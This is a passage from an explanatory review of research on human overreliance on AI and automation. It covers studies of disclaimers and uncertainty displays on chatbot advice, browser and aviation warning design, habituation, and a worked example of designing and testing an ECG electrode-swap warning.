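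Knowing the error rate didn't protect people either. Students who had not been told an error rate later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, the most accurate estimate of any group, yet they followed wrong advice most often.

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size between two experiments. Pooling them gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points in how often people followed wrong advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 16 points, so the warning probably has a modest effect. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people without the AI.

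### Does the error persist after the AI is gone?

People kept making some of the AI's errors after it was turned off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the relevant samples. Those who had used it with a warning misclassified 15%, and those who had never used it misclassified 6%.

The warning probably reduced this lasting effect, as Vicente and Matute conclude. Pooling the second and third experiments gives a reduction of about 12 points, with an interval from 5 to 18. Their own argument doesn't establish this, however. They argue that only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

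The warning didn't clearly stop people from applying the AI's bias to new cases. Five of the final samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these samples in line with the AI's bias and unwarned people 66%, a difference that was not significant.

Vicente and Matute also expected people to reject the AI's false negatives more often than its false positives, since missing a disease seems worse than wrongly suspecting one. In the first experiment, participants did make more errors when the AI's mistakes were false positives. The second and third experiments tested this directly and found no significant difference, although the result in the third was close to significant (*p* = 0.06). The participants weren't doctors and faced no penalty for either mistake, so they may have had little reason to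 treat the two differently.

### Did the warning improve judgement or only lower agreement?

In the second experiment, the warning improved judgement. Warned people followed wrong advice less often than unwarned people, and they made no more errors on the mirror-image samples. Across the 50 samples that the AI got right, both groups agreed with it 98% to 99% of the time.

Warned people seem to have achieved this while still benefiting from the AI's correct labels. In the third experiment, their error rate on the mirror-image samples was 5% with the AI, compared with 13% for people without it.

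However, the task could hardly have shown any harm from being too suspicious, because anyone who doubted a label could look at the cells and usually classify the sample correctly. People working without the AI made errors on about 3% of the 60 samples, compared with about 6% for both groups that used it, so someone who distrusted all of its advice would have done well. In a task where the AI is more accurate than the person, the same distrust could lead to more errors. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

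### Do disclaimers help people use a chatbot?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in each of two photographed jars. Everyone answered each question alone, saw the model's advice and then answered again.

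A quarter of the participants saw ordinary advice. Another quarter saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Of the other two groups, one saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and the other saw advice that left out the final answer.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. This ratio can be misleading because it can rise when people merely become more suspicious. If they follow 80% of helpful advice and 60% of unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.33. If both rates drop by 30 percentage points, it rises to 1.67, even though people now reject half of the helpful advice.

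Of the three changes, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on the reasoning questions. It also led people to follow wrong advice less often and right advice more often. With the beans, it made people give the advice less weight but didn't significantly improve the ratio.

This difference makes sense if a disclaimer works by making people check. People can test an argument about a reasoning question using only the question itself, just as they could check the tissue samples by eye. A photograph of a jar hides many of the beans, so people have little to check the model's estimate against. However, each person answered only two questions of each kind, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see under every answer.

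The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36% of the reasoning questions right before seeing the advice and 46% after. The advice was right half the time, so someone who always copied it would have scored about 50%. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would have scored 62%.

### Do people use a model's expressions of doubt?

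Unlike a general disclaimer, an expression of doubt about a particular answer could in principle show people which answers to check. Its wording may matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The first-person phrase may have worked better because it sounds more like a warning from someone who knows their own limits, but this explanation is only a guess.

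A much larger experiment found that expressions of doubt had little influence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a mock-up of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with sources.

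In Warren and colleagues' study, people rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 3.77 to answers that came with high confidence and 3.62 to those that came with low confidence. They also rated right answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, and the two effects did not interact significantly. If every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the gap in ratings would have grown to only about 0.3 points, so even perfect labels might have had little influence on these people. But they were rating a stranger's conversation, and someone about to take the drug might pay more attention.

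The effect may be weak partly because people interpret "confidence" differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or based on the source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. A confidence display might lead that person to check less.

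### Does it help to mark the doubtful words?

A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, so a single confidence score may not show people which parts to check. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to agree.

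One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw red shading on individual words, with darker shading for greater uncertainty. The fourth group saw no indication of uncertainty.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
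| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

(These acceptance rates come from the paper's text. Its table gives slightly different ones, such as 47% instead of 52% for wrong answers with no display.)

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The shading increased overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, although a warning should reduce it. Readers may have taken unshaded words as approved, but the experiment didn't test that.

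The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. If so, it should have made them better at rejecting wrong answers, and it didn't. A detailed diagram may instead have made further checking seem unnecessary. One participant said the tool had already summarised "all key information".

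In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice on the reasoning questions. But they also followed somewhat less correct advice, and the ratio between the two did not improve significantly. In the bean task, highlighting made people significantly less willing to adopt good advice in full. Highlighting increased agreement in one experiment and reduced it in the other, but it did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad in either.

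### Can a model's confidence reveal its own mistakes?

A person can check a GPS position against Loran-C because the two use different signals. A language model's stated confidence comes from the same system as its answer, so whatever caused a wrong answer may also produce high stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues describe three ways to estimate a model's confidence, and all three have this weakness.

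The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, although a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. The third uses the probabilities with which the model chose its words. Models build text from pieces that can be smaller than a word, and Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of a word with *n* pieces as

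1 − exp[(ln *p*₁ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*],

where *p* is the probability of each piece. A word whose three pieces had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an uncertainty of about 29%.

A word's probability measures how likely the model was to choose that word, which can differ from how likely the statement is to be true. A model could assign similar probabilities to "starts" and "begins", so that a harmless word gets strong shading, and then give a dangerous dose with a probability near 1. Readers who use the shading to judge what is true would check the harmless word instead of the dose.

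To be useful as a cue, confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its average accuracy, but it gives no hint about which answers to check. Suppose instead that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and marks some as doubtful:

| Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Share of marked answers that are wrong | Share of unmarked answers that are wrong |
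|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 27% | 19% |

In the second row, the model is overconfident, and an unmarked answer is hardly more likely to be right than the average answer. Anyone who assumes an unmarked answer is right would be better off without the marks.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably express uncertainty, and Villavicencio and colleagues report that models' confidence estimates often remain too high even when the answers are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such estimates in their experiment, so the poor results may reflect poor estimates as much as people's failure to use them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, so a designer who wants to display a newer model's confidence should first measure how often it is low when that model is wrong.

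Asking the model follow-up questions doesn't provide an independent check either. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 47 cases. After follow-up prompting, people changed their answers in only 3 of the 47, and their accuracy did not improve. Follow-up questions can still expose a contradiction. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car dated to 2008 and later said 2006, so the participant could tell that at least one date was wrong, but not which one.

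### Does it help to make people think first?

Making people think before they see the advice can give them evidence that doesn't come from the model. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such steps, which they called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance on AI. In the soldier-detection studies, too, most people who had answered before seeing the detector's results later chose to rely on themselves, even though the detector performed better.

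Bo and colleagues had everyone answer alone before seeing the advice, so their experiment can't show how much that step helped. They included the step because they thought people who see the advice immediately might engage less with the task and rely on the model more. Even after answering alone, people scored lower on the reasoning questions than they would have by copying the advice.

They did test a different kind of friction, in which the model argued for an answer without stating it. In the bean task, it left out the last step of the calculation. This made people better at rejecting bad advice in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. People also tended to follow good advice less often, and this drop was clear in the bean task when even a small move towards the model's estimate counted as following it. Some people may have decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the effort.

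The more skilled people are, the better they can judge whether an AI is wrong by comparing its answer with their own. Suppose a question has five options, the AI is right half the time, and the person and the AI make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If someone who is right 36% of the time disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is wrong rises only from 50% to 57%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, it rises to 91%. Answering first should therefore help experts much more than beginners, who are most likely to need the advice.

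## How can a warning be designed and tested so that people act on it?

People act on a warning more often when it interrupts what they are doing and makes the safer choice obvious. But a warning can increase compliance without improving people's ability to tell a real failure from a false alarm, so a designer has to test both.

### At which stage does a warning fail?

Researchers who study safety signs and product labels often use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes it as a chain that starts with the source of a warning and ends with a person's behaviour. A later version, in *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter), splits attention into two stages and accounts for the person's characteristics and surroundings, such as poor lighting or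 other people.

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) turned the stages into questions for testing browser warnings. The last column below adapts that idea to automation.

| Stage | What has to happen | Sign that the warning failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A person or system detects the problem and sends a warning | The aid fails and no warning goes out |
| Channel and delivery | The warning reaches the person's eyes, ears or skin | The log shows a warning that nobody could have seen or heard |
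| Attention switch | The person turns to it | They say afterwards that there was no warning |
| Attention maintenance | They stay with it long enough to take it in | They dismiss it at once and can't repeat what it said |
| Comprehension and memory | They know what is wrong and what to do | They name the wrong fault or the wrong action |
| Attitudes and beliefs | They think it is true | They explain it correctly but call it a false alarm |
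| Motivation | They think acting is worth the trouble | They believe it but carry on, for example to save time |
| Behaviour | They do the right thing in time | They try, but too late or with the wrong control |

On the *Royal Majesty*, the external alarm was not connected, so its warning was never delivered. The letters "SOL" and "DR" did not attract attention, and the lookouts' reports did not change the second officer's beliefs.

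Losses add up across the stages of the model. If 90% of the people who reach each of the six stages after delivery pass it, only about 53% of those who received the warning act on it. But people sometimes skip stages and still end up safe, so the model is better for diagnosing why a warning failed than for predicting how many people will obey it.

### Should a warning block the task?

Computer security has some of the best evidence on this question, because researchers can see what people do after a warning. Egelman and colleagues tested warnings about phishing, in which criminals use imitation websites to steal personal information. Sixty people made small purchases from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, for what they thought was a study of online shopping. The researchers then sent them fake emails about the orders, with links to imitation login pages.

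Two of the warnings blocked the page until the person chose to leave or continue. The third was a small box that gave no choices or recommendations. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who was already typing dismissed it by accident.

| Warning | People | Saw it | Read all of it | Understood it | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocks the page | 20 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
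| Internet Explorer, blocks the page | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small box | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 9 |

The small box was no better than no warning. Blocking the page clearly helped, but nearly half of the people with Internet Explorer's blocking warning still went on to the fake site. That warning looked much like the browser's routine warning about expired security certificates, and half the group said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. One person who did trust it reasoned that the site "couldn't be that bad" because the browser still let them continue.

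Egelman and colleagues grouped people by the browser they already used, so some of the Firefox warning's advantage may come from differences between users. The comparison between the two Internet Explorer warnings is fairer, since both groups used the same version.

Two people who were shown the blocking Internet Explorer warning never read it. They closed the window, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before giving up. They thought the website was broken, but they were safe because the page stayed blocked by default.

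A designer can also briefly block only the risky choice. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that did this to redirect attention to the most important information. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, reports that such small hurdles have improved people's decisions about installing software.

### Can people obey a warning they don't understand?

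Felt and colleagues redesigned the warning that Google's Chrome browser displays when it can't establish a secure connection to a website. They replaced the technical text with a short, plain message, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In summer 2014, they assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings and recorded how often people turned back.

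| Text | Visual design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, while the visual design nearly doubled the rate at which people heeded the warning. When Google released the grey version to everyone, that rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

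The new text hardly improved people's understanding. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malicious software on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49.2% chose the second answer, which was correct, compared with 37.7% with the old text and the 50% expected from guessing.

Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks, and badly configured websites trigger many false ones. They therefore measured compliance and can't say whether people got better at telling real attacks from false alarms. That may not matter much for a browser, because turning back from a harmless website is only a minor inconvenience.

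A warning should make one button prominent only if the designer knows which choice is safer. With automation, the choice that looks cautious can be the dangerous one. A driver who switches off a working steering system by mistake may be worse off than one who ignores the warning. Understanding the warning also matters more with automation than in a browser. A Chrome user is safe after one click, but someone who rejects an aid's output usually has to do the task themselves.

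Blocking can be used only for tasks that can be delayed, such as a diagnosis that a program holds back until a doctor responds. A car can't pause in front of an obstacle while the driver reads the warning.

### Do people stop responding to a repeated warning?

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked responses to permission warnings for three weeks. Adherence fell substantially, but it fell more slowly and stayed high among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports the benefit as "20 percent more of the time", without specifying whether that means 20 percentage points or a relative increase of a fifth.

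Wogalter and colleagues describe a similar result with alcohol labels. People who saw several warnings in rotation learned more about the hazards than people who saw a single label, but this doesn't show that they drank more safely.

Varying the look of a warning makes it harder to recognise in a cockpit or control room, where operators learn to identify an alarm by its colour and sound. A designer could keep the colour and sound constant and vary the border or layout, but none of these studies tested this.

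Showing fewer warnings may be the better remedy. The Chrome warning kept its effect for months, and Felt and colleagues note that most users saw it once a month or less. A warning about a rare failure will also be rare if it has few false alarms. The greater danger then is that it resembles another message people dismiss every day, as Internet Explorer's warning did.

### How early should a warning appear?

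An early warning gives people more time to act but also more time to delay. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* with students who supervised five simulated drones. The students had to steer the drones around hazard zones while searching photographs for objects. A hazard flashed blue as a cue.

For some of the 45 students, the cue appeared as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, on average 41 seconds before the drone could reach it. For the others, it appeared only when a program predicted that the student wouldn't deal with the hazard in time. The program used where the student had been looking and how much time was left to make this prediction. These cues came about 27 seconds before possible damage.

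Drones were damaged 2.7 times per ten-minute session with the early cue and 3.8 times with the late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the early cue, students more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and didn't come back in time. With the late cue, they tended to miss the problem altogether more often, though this second difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). An early cue followed by a reminder might prevent both kinds of mistake, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

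Highlighting the right hazard made a clearer difference than timing the cue. In an earlier experiment with 22 students, Gartenberg and colleagues made a random hazard flash instead of the relevant one. Damage roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 4.0 incidents per session. Every student had some kind of cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether a misplaced cue is worse than none.

An alert can also stop people from stepping in too soon. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) describes an experiment with remote operators monitoring automated vehicles. Their display showed a timer for each stopped vehicle and a visual alert after 10 seconds. Operators intervened more when the researchers removed the alert, although the researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help.

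The researchers conclude that feedback about the vehicle's state reassured operators that they could leave it alone. A simpler explanation is that operators treated the alert as the point to start worrying, so they waited for it. Under either explanation, the same alert could delay help to a vehicle that needs it within 10 seconds. Designers should therefore base the delay before an alert on how quickly real problems become serious.

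### How should urgent warnings differ from routine ones?

Aviation has a detailed answer. The US rule on flight-crew alerts in large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks them by how soon the crew must notice and respond:

| Level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes | Perhaps, afterwards | Any except red or green |

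Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two of the senses of sight, hearing and touch. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence these signals, unless they have to be continuous. An alert must stop when its cause is gone, and designers must keep false and nuisance alerts to a minimum.

These levels show urgency, whereas those of a graded alarm show how likely a problem is. A designer who warns about an unreliable aid has to consider both, since a fault can be urgent even when it is uncertain, and a certain fault can be harmless for the next hour.

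Presenting a warning to two senses mainly helps with the attention stages, and only if both signals are strong enough. The GPS unit on the *Royal Majesty* used sight and sound, but both signals were weak. The rule also requires alerts to be easy to detect and understand.

Some systems escalate a warning in stages when the person doesn't respond, but people can learn how long they can ignore the first stage, as Tesla drivers did. Escalation is therefore safest when the last stage still leaves enough time to respond.

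### A warning designed from start to finish

For example, a program might suggest a diagnosis from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, the trace called lead I comes out upside down, and the program may report heart damage that the patient doesn't have. The numbers in this example are invented.

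The designer should first ask whether a warning is the right solution. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) describe warnings as one of several ways to control a hazard, and plugs that fit only one electrode might prevent some of these mistakes. The program could also withhold a diagnosis whenever lead I is upside down. But a heart on the right side of the chest, which a few people have, can produce a similar trace, so someone still has to check the wires.

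To decide whether to warn, the software compares lead I with the chest traces, which swapping the electrodes leaves largely unchanged. It doesn't use the program's confidence in its diagnosis, because that could be high even when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose nurses swap the electrodes in 1 recording in 100, and the software detects 90% of the swaps and raises false alarms on 0.5% of correct recordings. In 10,000 recordings, it would give 90 true warnings and about 50 false ones, so about 64% of warnings would be true. A nurse who makes 20 recordings a day would see a warning every three or four working days.

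The warning appears as soon as the recording ends, before the diagnosis and while the patient is still connected, so checking the wires takes a few seconds.

This message is what aviation calls a caution, because the nurse must know at once but no serious harm will occur in the next ten seconds. It is amber and comes with two short tones that the machine uses for nothing else. It should look completely different from minor notices, such as the one for low printer paper.

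**Wording.** Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts: a signal word, the hazard, its consequences and an instruction. They add that a designer can leave out any part that the others make obvious. The message could read:

> **Caution: arm electrodes may be swapped.** Lead I is upside down, so the diagnosis may be wrong. Compare the wires with the picture, then record again.

The message also has all four properties of a usable cue.

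The program hides its diagnosis until the nurse responds to the warning, and closing the message by reflex doesn't reveal it. A large button starts a new recording. If the wires are already correct, the nurse can say so by clicking a smaller link that reads "Wires are correct", which sends the trace to a doctor who reads it without the program's diagnosis. The warning disappears when a new recording has a normal lead I.

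### How should the designer test it?

Wogalter and colleagues recommend testing a warning while it is still easy to change. A designer could show a draft to a dozen nurses, ask them to think aloud, and use the stages of C-HIP to identify where they go wrong. If several think "lead I" refers to a loose wire, the designer should reword the text.

Next, an experiment randomly assigns nurses to work with or without the warning. Each nurse handles 30 realistic recordings, one of which has swapped electrodes. The main outcome is whether the nurse accepts the wrong diagnosis. Only the first failure counts, because seeing an aid fail changes how people treat it afterwards, as happened in Manzey's experiment.

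Each nurse therefore supplies one yes-or-no result, which makes the experiment large. To compare two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If the warning cuts wrong acceptance from 40% to 25%, the experiment needs about 152 people per group. If the warning cuts it only to 30%, the experiment needs about 356 per group.

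Checking must also have a downside for participants. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, gave 60 students an alarm that signalled when to check a hidden window in a mining game. The students checked after about 97% of alarms, whether the system's false-alarm rate was 3% or 15%. They lost 3 points for each second they looked away from the main task but gained 100 for a successful check, so ignoring an alarm made little sense. In the ECG test, nurses should have a queue of patients, so that repeating a recording delays the next patient.

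Experimenters should record what people do, because what people say they would do is weaker evidence. But behaviour can be misread. In the field test described in *Effectiveness of a phishing warning in field settings*, almost everyone who saw a warning on a fake site entered an incorrect password. This could be mistaken for a precaution, but interviews showed that only one person had done it on purpose. A short interview after the failure would likewise show whether a nurse repeated the recording because of the electrodes or for an unrelated reason.

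#### Counting good advice that people reject

The test must also measure how often nurses reject correct diagnoses, both after a false warning and when there is no warning. When failures are rare, even a small rise in these rejections can outweigh the benefit. If the software detects 90 swaps in 10,000 recordings, a 15-percentage-point fall in wrong acceptance prevents about 14 errors. If nurses also became 5 points more likely to reject correct diagnoses from the 9,900 good recordings, they would reject 495 more. The warning would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis were about 37 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

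That could be true here, since a needless second recording takes a couple of minutes and a false report of heart damage may lead to treatment. The designer should still set the acceptable rise before seeing the results. Suppose nurses reject 10% of good diagnoses without the warning, and the designer wants to rule out a rise of 5 percentage points or more. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 445 independent decisions per group. The 152 nurses make 29 such decisions each, so the experiment should be large enough for this test unless a few nurses account for most of the rejections.

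#### Testing again later

A single session can't show habituation, so the designer needs a second test after, say, four weeks of ordinary use. By then a nurse who makes 20 recordings a day will have seen five or six warnings, about two of them false.

The cleanest plan is to have half of each group first see the program fail in the first session and the other half four weeks later. That takes four groups of 152, or 608 people, plus extra to cover dropouts. Testing the same 304 people twice requires fewer people, but everyone will already have seen the program fail by the second test. If that experience halves both error rates, to 20% and 12.5%, the second test would need about 379 people per group to detect the difference.

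Field records can supplement the retest, because laboratory rates don't always match ordinary use. Several laboratory studies found that most people ignored browser warnings. But in *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million real warnings and found that people continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software, and a quarter of Chrome's. A hospital could log how often nurses repeat the recording after the warning, and how often lead I then comes out the right way up. If nurses increasingly choose "Wires are correct" and doctors then find swapped electrodes, the nurses have stopped checking.
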